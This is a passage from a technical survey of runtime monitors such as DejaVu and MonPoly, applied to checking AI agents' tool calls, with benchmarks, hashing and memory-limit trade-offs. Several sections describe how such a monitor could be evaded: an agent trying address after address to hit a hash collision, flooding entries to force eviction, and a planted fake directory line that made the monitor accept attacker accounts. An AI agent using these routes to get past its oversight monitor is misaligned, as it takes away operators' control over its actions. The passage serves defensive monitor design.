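On the longest ACCESS trace, DejaVu took about 33 microseconds per event and MonPoly about 53 milliseconds, which makes DejaVu about 1,600 times as fast. This is the largest ratio in the table between two finished runs, although Havelund and colleagues write of "a factor up to 3000". MonPoly's unfinished run on FILE implies a ratio of at least 1,900, so a factor of 3,000 is possible but cannot be confirmed from the table.

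The ratio between MonPoly's and DejaVu's running times depends strongly on trace length. When the ACCESS trace became a hundred times longer, MonPoly's running time grew about 30,000-fold and DejaVu's 12-fold. MonPoly was faster on the shortest ACCESS trace. On the longest traces, DejaVu took about twice as long with 60 bits as with 20, although Havelund and colleagues consider the effect of extra bits minor.

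The traces were well suited to BDDs. Each began with a large number of logins, openings or arrivals, so that the monitor had to accumulate data, and ended with a smaller number of closing events. A sample output in the tool's documentation shows how uneven this was. Its event counts add up to the length of the longest ACCESS trace:

| Event | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| open | 520,001 |
| login | 500,000 |
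| close | 40,002 |
| access | 20,002 |
| logout | 20,001 |

If most of these values are distinct, the monitor ends up with close to half a million users and half a million files. Because DejaVu numbers the values in order of appearance, both sets consist mostly of consecutive numbers during the long first phase. Each diagram therefore needs only about 20 nodes, whereas MonPoly has to handle hundreds of thousands of rows.

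In an agent session that closes its files, the stored relation might have 40 entries throughout, so the experiment is more informative about rules like R1, where nothing removes entries. Even for those rules, speed would rarely decide the choice of tool for a single agent. The invented session has one event every 1.7 seconds, and MonPoly took 5.6 milliseconds per event in the slower of the two short runs, on FILE. Speed matters more for a service that monitors a thousand such sessions, which would produce about 590 events per second. At 5.6 milliseconds per event, MonPoly would keep more than three processor cores busy. DejaVu took 57 microseconds per event on the FILE trace of 110,004 events, and at that speed it would use about 3% of one core.

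### Why the queue rule was difficult

MonPoly checked FIFO faster than DejaVu on the short trace and was the only tool to finish the longer one. Havelund and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the last part of the rule, which requires items to leave in the order they arrived. An agent could face a similar rule if it had to answer support tickets in the order they came in.

To check this part, the monitor has to track, for any two items x and y, whether x entered before y. With 5,000 items there are about 12.5 million such pairs, and with 10,000 there are about 50 million. When the trace doubled in length, MonPoly's running time increased by a factor of 7.2, close to the factor of eight expected if the time per event is proportional to the number of pairs.

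DejaVu's difficulty probably comes from the order of the bits, although the experiment did not test this. Items are numbered in order of arrival, so "x entered before y" means that x has the smaller number. A BDD that alternates between the bits of x and y can compare the two numbers with at most three nodes per bit, because it only has to track whether they have been equal so far. In the 2017 example, all the bits of one variable come before those of the other, so the diagram must distinguish every possible x before it reaches the first bit of y. For 5,000 items, this takes at least 5,000 nodes, and DejaVu has to process a diagram of this size at every event. That fits its average of 39 milliseconds per event on FIFO, over a thousand times as long as on ACCESS. The bit order doesn't explain why DejaVu ran out of memory with 40 bits, since unused bits should add few nodes.

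### Later speed comparisons

Havelund and colleagues expected their monitor to run faster if written in a language such as C, and Ulus (2026) confirms this in *Reelay*. Ulus, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has extended Reelay to rules with variables. For rules without time limits, it uses the same BDD method as DejaVu. Reelay is written in C++ and DejaVu in Scala, and they use different BDD libraries. Ulus ran both on logs of about a million events from DejaVu's benchmarks and measured the average time per event.

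| Benchmark | DejaVu | Reelay |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 19.5 µs | 15.1 µs |
| Commands | 3.8 µs | 1.0 µs |
| File operations | 13.4 µs | 9.6 µs |
| Locks, basic rules | 11.9 µs | 4.2 µs |
| Locks, data races | 9.2 µs | 5.9 µs |
| Locks, deadlocks | 36.6 µs | 4.0 µs |

Reelay was between 1.3 and 9 times as fast. Some of the difference may come from reading the logs, since the two tools used different file formats. All the times are far below what an agent would notice. Ulus did not include MonPoly in this comparison.

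Monitors that store tables have also become faster. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues extend VeriMon to join more than two tables at once, which helps with rules that combine three conditions, each about a different pair of variables. For some tables of n rows, the three-way join has a number of rows proportional to n, but joining any two of the tables first produces a number proportional to n². The new method builds the result column by column and never holds more rows than the largest input table or the final result, whichever is larger. Basin and colleagues leave open whether the same idea would speed up "and" between BDDs, and they call DejaVu's performance "incomparable" to MonPoly's, meaning that neither tool is faster in every case.

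Reese, Silva and Traytel go further in *TimelyMon*, writing that storing finite tables instead of BDDs "benefits performance". They give no measurements of DejaVu to support this, and DejaVu could not have run their main test rules, which refer to the future. Their tool, TimelyMon, accepts events in any order and can use several processor cores. When they used one core and supplied the events in order, TimelyMon's running time grew faster with trace length than MonPoly's and more slowly than VeriMon's. In Raszyk's experiments, by contrast, VeriMon had an advantage over MonPoly because its running time did not increase with the length of the window. The window in the TimelyMon test was only seven time units long, so the two results need not conflict.

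In *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues ran MonPoly and DejaVu on the same past-only rules. One of these rules, adapted to an agent, would look for a value a that appeared in an event P(a, b), later in Q(a, c) and now in R(a, d). They generated streams of 1,000 to 60,000 events per second and drew the values at random from a billion possibilities. BDDs have much less regularity to exploit in these streams than in the 2017 traces, because the relations link unrelated values.

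The experiment tested whether running several copies of a monitor in parallel makes monitoring faster. A separate program sends each event only to the copies that need it, according to the values in the event. For R2, for example, all events about one file can go to the same copy, which then stores only its share of the files. With up to 16 copies, throughput improved substantially for both tools. For rules with several variables, some events have to go to more than one copy, so total memory use can rise even though each copy stores less.

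Schneider and colleagues also had to work around a difference in the tools' output. MonPoly reports which values violate a rule, but DejaVu reports only the event at which the violation occurs. This is enough for R1, because the event contains the recipient's address. In the end-of-session check for files left open, the event is just "end", so someone would have to find the file names in the log.

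These results don't show whether the gap between MonPoly and DejaVu is still as large as it was in 2017. The factor of 1,600 comes from the versions of the two programs at that time, run on a trace where hundreds of thousands of values accumulated in order. There is no good reason to expect the same factor for rules that relate values to each other in irregular ways.

### Comparing values for more than equality

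Numbering values by order of appearance preserves only whether two values are the same. DejaVu checks x = y by comparing the two codes bit by bit, but it cannot check x < y this way. If an agent pays $650 and then $20, the amounts get the codes 000 and 001, so the larger amount has the smaller code. Havelund and colleagues noted this limitation of their method in 2017.

By 2020, DejaVu's documentation also listed <, <=, > and >= for comparing two variables or a variable with a constant. One of its examples is an auction in which each bid for an item must be higher than the previous ones. These comparisons depend on the actual values, so DejaVu cannot use a fixed diagram based only on the codes. For n amounts in no particular order, "x < y" holds for n(n − 1)/2 pairs with no simple pattern, and BDDs compress such relations badly.

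The logging program can often do the comparison before the monitor sees the event. For a rule that payments above $1,000 need approval, it can check the amount and write either small_payment(a) or large_payment(a). The monitor then needs no number for the amount. In *TP-DejaVu*, Havelund, Katsaros and colleagues also divide the work, combining an operational specification with a declarative one. They describe a trade-off between how expressive a specification language is and how much work the monitor must do for each event.

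### Storing time in the diagram

The 2017 version of DejaVu did not support time limits, so it could not check R3, which allows a transfer only within 24 hours of an approval. *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs* (Havelund and Peled, 2020) extended the method to events with time stamps.

In the extended version, each entry of a relation has an age as well as its values, and the diagram stores the age in extra bits. For R3, an approval enters the relation with age 0. At the next event, the monitor adds the elapsed time to all the ages and removes the entries whose age exceeds the limit. It does this with operations on the whole diagram instead of going through the accounts one by one.

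The ages need only a limited number of bits. Let δ be the rule's time limit and Δ the time since the last event. If Δ is greater than δ, the monitor uses δ + 1 instead, because every earlier entry has expired in either case. A stored age is at most δ, so after the addition no age is above

δ + (δ + 1) = 2δ + 1

For R3 with time in hours, δ is 24 and the largest number is 49, which fits into 6 bits. Ages in minutes need 12 bits, and ages in seconds need 18.

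Ages can make a relation much less regular. Without them, the set of 20,000 files needs 15 nodes. If the agent opened the files at different times, each file has its own age, and the diagram has to distinguish the files to store the right age for each. The ages also change whenever time passes, even if no entry arrives or leaves. A monitor that stores each event's time stamp instead, as in the earlier account of R3, doesn't need these updates.

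Ulus measured how much the time limit affects running time. Each of two benchmarks came in three versions with increasing limits.

| Benchmark | DejaVu | Reelay |
|---|---|---|
| Timed access 25-50 | 13.7 µs | 5.4 µs |
| Timed access 25-60 | 99.2 µs | 6.1 µs |
| Timed access 25-70 | did not finish | 6.5 µs |
| Timed commands 25-50 | 7.9 µs | 5.4 µs |
| Timed commands 25-60 | 7.9 µs | 5.5 µs |
| Timed commands 25-70 | did not finish | 5.5 µs |

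DejaVu failed to finish either benchmark within the time allowed once the limit was large enough, while Reelay became only slightly slower. Ulus attributes this to how each tool represents time. Reelay extends its existing method for timed rules without variables, which works with sets of time intervals, and doesn't encode time as bits in the BDD.

If these results carry over to agents, R3 with time stamps in seconds would be a poor fit for DejaVu, because R3's limit of 86,400 is far larger than any in the benchmarks. Measuring time in hours lowers the limit to 24, and the ages in the invented session then change at most 48 times instead of at almost every event. But if the logging program rounds every time stamp down to a full hour, a difference of 24 can correspond to an actual age of almost 25 hours. Setting the limit to 23 ensures that no approval counts for more than a day, but some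 will expire up to an hour early.

DejaVu's notation allows "at most d ago" and "more than d ago", but has no operator for a window with two limits. Joining these conditions with "and" is not equivalent, because a different event can satisfy each one. Suppose a transfer requires an approval between 1 and 24 hours old, and someone approved account 17 twice, 30 minutes ago and 27.5 hours ago. The recent approval satisfies "at most 24 hours ago" and the old one satisfies "more than 1 hour ago", so the combined rule allows the transfer, although neither approval is the right age.

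DejaVu reads time stamps only if the log file's name contains ".timed.". Otherwise, it treats every event as happening at time 0, so approvals never expire and R3 accepts a transfer to any account that someone has ever approved.

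## Discarding values that no longer matter, and approximating the rest

By the end of the invented session, DejaVu's lookup table for R2 holds 20,000 file names, although only about 40 files are open. The monitor could delete almost all of these names without changing any later verdict. Under R1 it cannot safely delete any directory addresses, so saving memory means accepting occasional errors, limiting how many addresses the monitor stores, or moving them to disk.

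### When a monitor can forget a value

In 2018, Havelund and Peled described how DejaVu can find unnecessary values while it runs, first in *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* and then in *BDDs on the run*. They let a monitor forget a value if no stored relation distinguishes it from a value that has never appeared.

Two values a and b are "analogous" for column x of a relation if the rows with a in x and the rows with b in x form identical sets once x is removed. In a relation with only one column, this means that both values are in the relation or neither is.

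Suppose a closed file a passes the test, and b is a file that has never appeared, so the monitor has no record of it. Exchanging a and b in every stored relation would change nothing, so the monitor would give the same verdicts whichever of the two the agent used next. It therefore doesn't need a record of a either.

| Rule | When the monitor can forget a value |
|---|---|
| R1: send only to a recipient seen in the directory | Never, if the address was in the directory; after the event, if the agent only tried to send to it |
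| R2: write only to an open file | When the agent closes the file |
| R3: transfer only within 24 hours of an approval | When the account's latest approval expires |
| R4: share only where access was granted | A file when nobody has access to it, a recipient when they have access to no file |
| No invoice paid twice | Never, once the agent has paid it |

The row for R3 applies the same principle to a rule with a time limit, which *BDDs on the run* leaves for future work.

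Because the test examines the stored relations, its result depends on how the rule is written. R2 would give the same verdicts if it also required "once open(f)", since a file that is open now was opened at some point. But the relation for "once open(f)" keeps every file ever opened, so a closed file would no longer look like an unseen one, and DejaVu could never forget it. No method can recognise every unnecessary value, so some misses of this kind are unavoidable.

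DejaVu's lowercase "exists" ranges only over the values seen so far, so forgetting a value would remove it from that range. To prevent this, the monitor would have to treat the set of all values seen so far as another stored relation, and then it could not forget any value.

### Finding the free numbers

DejaVu can apply the test to all values at once. Let R be the diagram of a stored relation after the last event, and let x be the column whose values the monitor wants to forget. The code with all bits set to 1 stands for unseen values, so the formula compares every other code with that one:

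free numbers for R = for all bits of the other columns: (R with every bit of x set to 1) ↔ R

The left side of "↔" gives the relation's result for an unseen value, and the right side gives its result for the value being tested. A number is free if the two sides agree for every combination of values in the other columns. DejaVu computes this diagram of free numbers for each relation that contains x, combines the diagrams with "and", and removes the reserved all-ones code.

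R2's relation has no other columns. An unseen file is not open, so the left side is 0 and the formula becomes "not R". Every number that does not belong to an open file is therefore free. The formula also becomes "not R" for R1, but there R contains every directory address, so none of their numbers ever becomes free.

For R4, the other column matters. Suppose Ann has been granted access to the budget and the minutes, Ben has been granted access to the minutes, and someone then revokes Ann's access to the budget. The budget now has no recipients, just like an unseen file, so its number can be reused. Ann's number stays in use because she still has access to the minutes. A single remaining grant keeps both its file and its recipient in the lookup table.

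If a rule contains "previous", the monitor must also test the relation beneath it, because it will use that relation at the next event. The one-hour rule from earlier contains "not previous close(f)", so the monitor must remember a closed file for one more event.

*BDDs on the run* works through R2 with two bits per file, which leaves three usable numbers. In the table, the monitor picks a free number whenever a new file appears.

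| Event | Lookup table | Open files | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. open(f1) | f1: 10 | f1 | 00, 01 |
| 2. open(f2) | f1: 10, f2: 01 | f1, f2 | 00 |
| 3. open(f3) | f1: 10, f2: 01, f3: 00 | f1, f2, f3 | none |
| 4–6. close(f1), close(f2), close(f3) | unchanged | none | none |
| 7. open(f1) | unchanged | f1 | none |
| 8. open(f4) | f1: 10, f4: 01 | f1, f4 | 00 |
| 9. write(f4, 2) | unchanged | f1, f4 | 00 |

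After event 6, the monitor could discard all three files, but it doesn't check for free numbers until it runs out. At event 7, f1 is still in the lookup table and keeps its old number. At event 8, the monitor has no number left for f4, so it runs the test. It finds that 00 and 01 are free, deletes f2 and f3 from the lookup table, and gives 01 to f4.

The monitor must delete the names because, if f2 still pointed to 01, it would treat f2 as f4 and allow a write to f2 even though f2 is closed. When f2 returns, the monitor treats it as a new file and gives it a free number. The verdicts are the same as if f2 had kept its old number. A program that runs the test in the middle of an event must also protect any numbers it has already looked up for that event, or it might give one of them to a second value.

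### The cost of a collection

*BDDs on the run* gives no timings for this process, called garbage collection. It warns that collecting too often may be inefficient, because the formula quantifies over all the bits of the other columns. It suggests collecting periodically or when the numbers are about to run out.

For R2, computing the free numbers takes a single negation. Updating the lookup table is slower, because DejaVu goes through all the names in it and deletes those whose numbers are free. How often it does this depends on the number of bits. The table below assumes that 40 files are open at any time and that the agent never returns to a closed file.

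| Bits per file | Names the table can hold | Collections in 48 hours | Time between collections | Names checked per new file, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | about 870 | 3 minutes | 2.7 |
| 8 | 255 | 92 | 31 minutes | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 20 | 2.4 hours | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the table can hold C names and L of them are still needed, each collection checks C names and frees C − L of them, so the average work per new value is C / (C − L) checks. This is at most 2 when C is at least 2L. If L reaches C, a collection frees nothing, and the monitor must add a bit or stop.

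With 10 bits and 100 bytes per name, the lookup table takes about 100 kB instead of 2 MB. For a service running 10,000 such sessions at once, this reduces the total from 20 GB to 1 GB. Fewer bits also limit the size of the diagrams, since a six-bit diagram has at most 29 nodes, however irregular the set of open files.

Collection affects the delay of single events more than the average delay. If checking a name takes 100 nanoseconds, a rough assumption, a collection delays one event by 0.1 milliseconds with 10 bits, and by 0.1 seconds with 20 bits and a full table. A monitor that blocks tool calls until it reaches a verdict can avoid this delay by collecting while the model generates its next call. *BDDs on the run* also suggests a tree that leads from each number to its name, so that the monitor visits only the names it will delete.

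For R4, quantifying over the recipient's bits may take longer than cleaning up the table. A diagram for 100,000 irregular pairs has about 90,000 nodes, and the time to quantify over 20 of its bits is hard to predict, so a latency guarantee for such a rule requires measuring that time.

### Discarding monitors for objects that no longer exist

A monitor can discard more data if it can determine that certain events will never happen. Jin, Meredith and colleagues (2011) apply this idea to Java programs in *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties*. Their system, RV, runs a separate small monitor for each combination of objects that a rule mentions, and a long run can create millions of these monitors.

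One rule concerns iterators, which step through the elements of a collection. A program breaks the rule if it creates an iterator, changes the collection, and then uses the iterator. An earlier system, JavaMOP, discarded the monitor for a collection and an iterator only after Java had deleted both objects. Collections usually outlive their iterators, so JavaMOP kept many monitors that could never report an error.

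Before the program starts, RV works out which events must still follow each event to complete the forbidden pattern. After a change to the collection, the pattern requires another use of the iterator. If Java has garbage-collected the iterator, the pattern can no longer be completed, so RV can discard the monitor even though the collection still exists.

RV removes unnecessary monitors lazily. It holds the objects through weak references, which don't prevent Java from deleting them. When RV next uses the part of its index that contains a deleted object, it detects the deletion and marks the monitors that are no longer needed. It removes each marked monitor from a data structure the next time it uses that structure, and Java reclaims the memory once no structure contains the monitor. Jin and colleagues found that removing monitors immediately almost always took more time than it saved.

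They tested five rules about iterators on DaCapo, a set of Java benchmark programs. RV slowed the programs down by 15% on average, compared with 33% for JavaMOP and 142% for another system, Tracematches, not counting runs that Tracematches failed to finish. The average includes many programs that hardly use iterators. RV's worst result for a single rule came from the iterator rule above on a program called bloat:

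| | Tracematches | JavaMOP | RV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 19,194% | 569% | 251% |
| Peak memory (4.9 MB without monitoring) | 7.7 MB | 146.8 MB | 79.0 MB |

In this test, RV created 1.9 million monitors and marked 1.8 million of them as unnecessary. Tracematches used far less memory but took much longer, so discarding more data does not necessarily make a monitor faster. The new method doesn't explain all of RV's advantage over JavaMOP. RV marked no monitors as unnecessary for a rule about synchronized collections, yet its peak memory on bloat was 48.3 MB, compared with 127.9 MB for JavaMOP. Jin and colleagues credit "some careful engineering" as well as lazy collection.

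Agents rarely provide such clear evidence that a value is gone. Once Java has deleted an object, the program can't use it again, but a language model can write any file name or address at any time. The method still works when a tool limits how long a value can be used. Suppose an agent may use each upload link only once, and the server rejects links that are more than an hour old. The monitor can then delete its record of a link after an hour, because the server will reject any later use.

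### Histories that cannot be shortened

Database researchers study the same problem under the name data expiration. *Logical Data Expiration* divides any method for shortening a history into three parts: what to store at the start, how to update it after each new state, and how to answer the original query from it. The method is correct if the answer always equals the one the full history would give. DejaVu's garbage collection meets this condition because DejaVu gives the same verdicts with and without it.

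For rules in past temporal logic, such a method can always make the amount of stored data independent of the length of the history. More expressive languages can make this much harder. *Logical Data Expiration* gives the example of a query that checks whether the same set of values has occurred at two different times. Such a query might detect loops in an agent's behavior by checking whether the set of open files at one checkpoint is the same as at an earlier one.

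To answer this query, the monitor has to store every distinct set that has occurred, since any of them could occur again. With 20 files there are about a million possible sets, and with 30 more than a billion, so storage can grow exponentially with the number of files. In the invented session, the number of events limits the monitor to storing at most 100,000 sets. The query needs a language with explicit variables for points in time, which is strictly more expressive than temporal logic. R1 to R4 cannot cause this growth.

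Counting can also make a fixed memory limit impossible. *Data Expiration and Aggregate Queries* (Toman, 2009) showed that counting queries in general need storage that grows faster than the logarithm of the history's length. For a restricted class of these queries, ordinary counters with logarithmic storage are enough. If a rule allows at most five e-mails to each recipient, the monitor can stop counting at five, so each count fits in three bits, but the monitor still has to store every recipient.

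### Replacing values with hashes

Under R1, all directory addresses are analogous to each other, but the monitor can't merge them into one entry because it has to recognise each address when the agent uses it. It can instead store a hash of each address in place of the full text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number with a fixed number of bits. Two different texts can get the same number, which is called a collision, and the monitor then can't tell them apart.

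*Randomized First-Order Monitoring with Hashing* (Schneider, 2022) added this method to MonPoly. The monitor picks a random hash function when it starts and inserts hashing steps into the rule, primarily where temporal operators store values. If a rule always compares several columns together, as R4 does with files and recipients, the monitor can combine them into a single hash. In a plain table of pairs, this replaces the two text values in each pair with one 63-bit number.

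Columns that a rule compares by size must stay unhashed, because a hash doesn't show which of two amounts is larger. The columns that MonPoly reports to the user must also stay unhashed. In R1, the reported value is the address itself, so hashing would save nothing. To avoid this, one can ask only whether some recipient violates the rule. The report then omits the address, which is still in the log's send event.

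Schneider also gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the probability of an error. It needs the largest sizes of the relations, but no assumptions about which values are likely to occur. For a rule of the form "A(x) only if B(x) happened before", the limit at each event is

3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ × (number of A values at the event) × (number of stored B values)

The first factor comes from the 63-bit hash function. For "write only to a file once opened", with one write at a time and 20,000 stored files, the probability of an error is at most 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per event. Even if all 100,000 events in the session were writes, the probability of any error would be below one in a billion.

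In a test on 147,194 Amazon reviews of gift cards, hashing reduced MonPoly's peak memory by 33% for a rule that looks for fake reviews. The calculated probability of any error in the whole run was below 2 × 10⁻⁶. Hashing saved little memory for another rule, which stored values of at most 14 bytes from the same data. On generated data with 100-character texts, hashing did not save memory for two of the formulas. For one of them, MonPoly had shared one table between two parts of the formula, and hashing made it create two copies. File paths are often long enough for hashing to save memory, but account numbers are usually too short.

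Schneider also ran DejaVu on two of the formulas, using traces with one event per step. DejaVu used 984 MiB and 972 MiB of memory, while MonPoly with hashing used 26 MiB and 12 MiB. Hashing made almost no difference on these smaller traces. It is unclear how much of DejaVu's memory use comes from the diagrams and how much from the program.

### Collisions among 20,000 values

The probability of an error depends on how the rule uses the stored values. Suppose a monitor stores b-bit hashes of n values. A new value matches at least one of them with a probability of about n / 2ᵇ. The probability that any two of the n values match each other is much higher, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. It is approximately

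1 − e^(−n(n − 1) / 2ᵇ⁺¹)

For an ideal hash function and n = 20,000, this gives:

| | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One new value matches a stored one | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 215,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Any two of the 20,000 values match | 4.5% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Memory for the hashes | 80 kB | 160 kB |

The first row applies when an agent writes to a file it has never opened. The second applies to the rule against paying an invoice twice, because the monitor compares each new invoice with all earlier ones. About one session in 22 would contain a false alarm with 32-bit hashes, but errors with 64-bit hashes are so rare that faults elsewhere in the system matter more.

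The 32-bit hashes take less than the 128 kB minimum for an exact monitor, but only because a monitor that uses hashes sometimes gives a wrong verdict. Replacing a 64-bit identifier with a 64-bit hash saves no memory.

A collision makes the monitor treat a new value as one it has seen before. Whether that is dangerous depends on the rule:

| Rule | Collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An unknown address matches a directory address | The monitor wrongly permits the send |
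| No invoice paid twice | A new invoice matches a paid one | The monitor wrongly blocks the payment |
| R2, on a write | An unopened file matches an open one | The monitor wrongly permits the write |
| R2, on a close | A closed file matches another that is still open | The monitor wrongly blocks writes to the open file |

R2 can both raise false alarms and miss violations, because its relation both gains and loses entries. Schneider calculates a separate limit for each kind of error, so a user can check the one that matters more.

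These calculations assume that the session's events don't depend on which hash function the monitor chose. An agent that sees which of its calls are blocked can violate this assumption by trying one address after another. With 32-bit hashes and 20,000 stored addresses, each new address has a 1 in 215,000 chance of getting through, though every failed attempt leaves a violation in the log. A fixed, public hash function would be worse, because an attacker could search for a colliding address on another computer and then need only one attempt. The monitor should therefore keep its randomly chosen hash function secret and use 64-bit hashes for permissions.

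### Setting a limit on the number of entries

Hashing makes entries smaller, but their number still grows. An operator can set a limit, such as 10,000 entries, but then has to decide what the monitor does when it reaches that limit. In the invented session, the relation for "write only to a file once opened" would reach 10,000 entries after 24 hours.

One option is for the monitor to refuse any action that would add an entry. The agent then couldn't open new files on the second day, but it could keep working with the first 10,000. Under the invoice rule, it couldn't make any more payments. Refusal never lets a violation through, as long as the monitor blocks the action itself. If the monitor only stops recording new invoices and lets the payments proceed, the agent can pay any later invoice twice.

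With eviction, the monitor deletes an old entry to make room for a new one. It then treats the deleted value as if it had never appeared, which is the opposite of the error hashing causes. Under R1, it blocks a send to an evicted address until the agent looks the address up again. Under the invoice rule, it allows a second payment of an evicted invoice. Eviction is therefore safer for permissions like R1, and hashing is safer for prohibitions like the invoice rule.

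| Method | Possible error under R1 | Possible error under the invoice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Permits a send to an unknown address | Blocks a new invoice |
| Limit with refusal | Blocks lookups of new addresses | Blocks new invoices |
| Limit with eviction | Blocks sends to evicted addresses | Permits a second payment |
| Database | None | None |

If the monitor always deletes the oldest entry, it will delete the entry for a file that the agent opened on the first morning, even if the agent still writes to that file every hour. Deleting the least recently used entry avoids this. Under either policy, an agent can remove an entry on purpose by adding enough new ones. For example, a single directory lookup with 10,000 results would push out all the other addresses.

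The monitor can make eviction safer by recording that it has happened. *Logical Data Expiration* describes databases that delete everything older than a certain date. No algorithm can determine in advance, for every query, whether the answer will depend on deleted data, but the database can detect that dependence while answering the query and report an error. Similarly, a monitor that has evicted invoices can report "unknown" when it doesn't find an invoice, then search the log on disk before allowing the payment.

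A database avoids both kinds of error. Basin and colleagues point out that a relational database can store the relations if they are all finite. *Logical Data Expiration* mentions an implementation for past temporal rules in which database triggers update the stored relations after each change. The data then survive a monitor crash, and several sessions can share a list of paid invoices.

The drawback of using a database is slower access. If a lookup takes a millisecond, 100,000 lookups add less than two minutes over 48 hours, which wouldn't noticeably slow an agent. An event that adds 60,000 pairs at once could take much longer than a single lookup. The operator also has to decide whether the monitor should block or allow calls when the database is unavailable.

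Combining a database with hashes removes most of the lookups for the invoice rule. The monitor keeps 32-bit hashes of all paid invoices in memory, which takes 80 kB for 20,000 invoices. If a new invoice's hash matches none of them, the invoice must be new, so the monitor can allow the payment immediately. Only a match requires a database lookup, to tell a real repeat from a collision. The monitor still has to write each new invoice to the database before the payment proceeds, so that a crash can't erase the record. Under R1, this arrangement avoids few lookups, because every legitimate send produces a match that the monitor has to confirm.

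## Measuring memory and per-event latency on agent traces

The sizes calculated so far come from an invented session. Researchers have also measured monitors on recorded agent traces. The results look excellent, but the traces were short and the monitors stored almost nothing, so anyone sizing a monitor for long sessions needs to run their own load test.

### MonPoly on recorded agent traces

Kekatos and colleagues replayed finished runs from agent-security benchmarks through MonPoly. Most of their speed measurements use STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that each combine harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence. They also made a log from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads.

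| Log | Events per second |
|---|---|
| STAC | 52,000–179,000 |
| STAC repeated 10 times | 452,000 |
| STAC repeated 50 times | 429,000 |
| Log derived from AgentDojo | about 800,000 |

Peak memory was between 8 and 14 MB throughout. Even at the lowest of these rates, MonPoly would process the invented session's 100,000 events in about two seconds. Monitoring a thousand such sessions would use about 1% of one processor core.

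These rates apply to a monitor with a nearly empty state. Before monitoring, a script reduced each tool call to its type of action and the number of the attack chain it belonged to. It dropped searches and other read-only calls, which left 357 time points for all 483 chains. The rule was that a risky action in chain c needs an earlier approval in the same chain:

for every c: risky_action(c) → once approval(c)

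The monitor has to store only the 6 of the 483 chains that contain an approval. With 50 copies of the log, the relation holds at most 300 chain numbers if each copy has its own numbering, and 6 if the copies share one. The monitor receives no file names, addresses or account numbers. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the monitor stores nothing there for a rule of this kind.

The runs were also very short. At the measured rates, 357 events take between 2 and 7 milliseconds, and the 17,850 events of the longest STAC log take about 42 milliseconds. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the short log to MonPoly's startup time. The similar rates for 10 and 50 copies indicate that MonPoly does not slow down merely because a log gets longer, but they can't show what happens when the log keeps introducing new values.

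Process memory is too coarse a measure for this purpose. The reported range is 6 MB wide, while 20,000 file names of 100 bytes each take only 2 MB. The rates are averages over a whole log, so they don't show how long the slowest event took.

### Rules that would accumulate values

Kekatos and colleagues also tested two rules that do need to remember data. The first allows a transfer only to a payee that has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

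for every p: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

The second rule allows an e-mail only to an address that an earlier tool result listed as a contact, which makes it close to R1. On banking runs by GPT-4o, the payee rule flagged 24% of harmless runs and 70% of successful attacks. The figures were 44% and 79% for a rule that flags every unapproved transfer. The e-mail rule reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Rules that remember values therefore seem to justify the memory they use.

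Under the payee rule, the relation gains every account in each transaction list the agent reads, including accounts it never pays. Kekatos and colleagues measured how often the rule fires, which doesn't show how large the relation became. Joining all the recorded runs into one long log would be of limited help, because many runs repeat the same user task with a different attack and would mostly add the same accounts again.

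An attacker can influence what this relation contains. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry, the monitor accepted the attacker's account or address in 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the e-mail runs that it had previously flagged. They then changed the rules to accept a value only from the answer to a lookup that the agent had issued, which stopped the tested attack without reducing detection. The change should also make it harder for an attacker to fill the monitor's memory, since under the original e-mail rule a message with 50,000 invented addresses in the right format could add 50,000 entries.

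None of the recorded benchmarks contains real time stamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs by hand to test three rules with time windows. One rule requires consent within the 24 hours before an export, and another requires authorisation within the 8 hours before an action. Like R3, both need one time stamp per value. The third raises an alarm when an agent operates the same device three times within six hours. Its MonPoly formula counts pairs of a device and an operation number, so repeated use of one device adds entries. A device that the agent operates every minute would have about 360 entries, although storing its last three time stamps would be enough to check the rule.

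These logs have five or six events each. Kekatos and colleagues also generated 1,400 traces for seven rules, with some events placed just inside or just outside a time window, and MonPoly gave the right verdict on every trace. That is good evidence that entries expire at the right moment, but the traces were not designed to make a relation large.

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything, is a better source of approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded conversations. In STAC, they found permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains, even when they searched the users' messages. If a script turned the permissions in τ-bench into events, a rule about approvals would store over a thousand entries instead of six.

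### Microsecond latencies on short mission traces

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* reports a median per-event latency of 4.9 microseconds on the medical-evacuation traces, with a 95th percentile of 10.3 microseconds and a 99th percentile of 13.3. On a second set of traces about military supplies, the median was 5.0 microseconds.

Each set's 65,000 measurements came from replaying the same 65 tool calls a thousand times. The calls are spread over 18 traces, an average of fewer than four per trace. The slowest call accounts for about 1.5% of the measurements, so the 99th percentile mainly describes that call. More replays would make the figures more precise but would not show what happens later in a longer session.

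The timings are also for monitors written in Python that run inside the simulation's process. The researchers ran MonPoly separately to check that its verdicts agreed, so the microsecond figures don't measure its speed. Calls that needed only a table lookup took about 1.4 microseconds. Others took longer because the monitor also searched a map for the shortest path between two locations. The search time depends on the size of the map, so it can stay the same as the session gets longer.

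Blocking the agent's tool calls affected it much more than computing verdicts did. In 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. For an agent that needs seconds per call, these extra steps take longer than thousands of checks at five microseconds each. The retries also lengthen the trace, so a load test should include some blocked calls.

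### Systems that examine the trace again at every call

A monitor's speed on short traces is a poor predictor of its speed on long ones if it rereads the trace for each new call. The systems proposed for agents differ in whether they do this.

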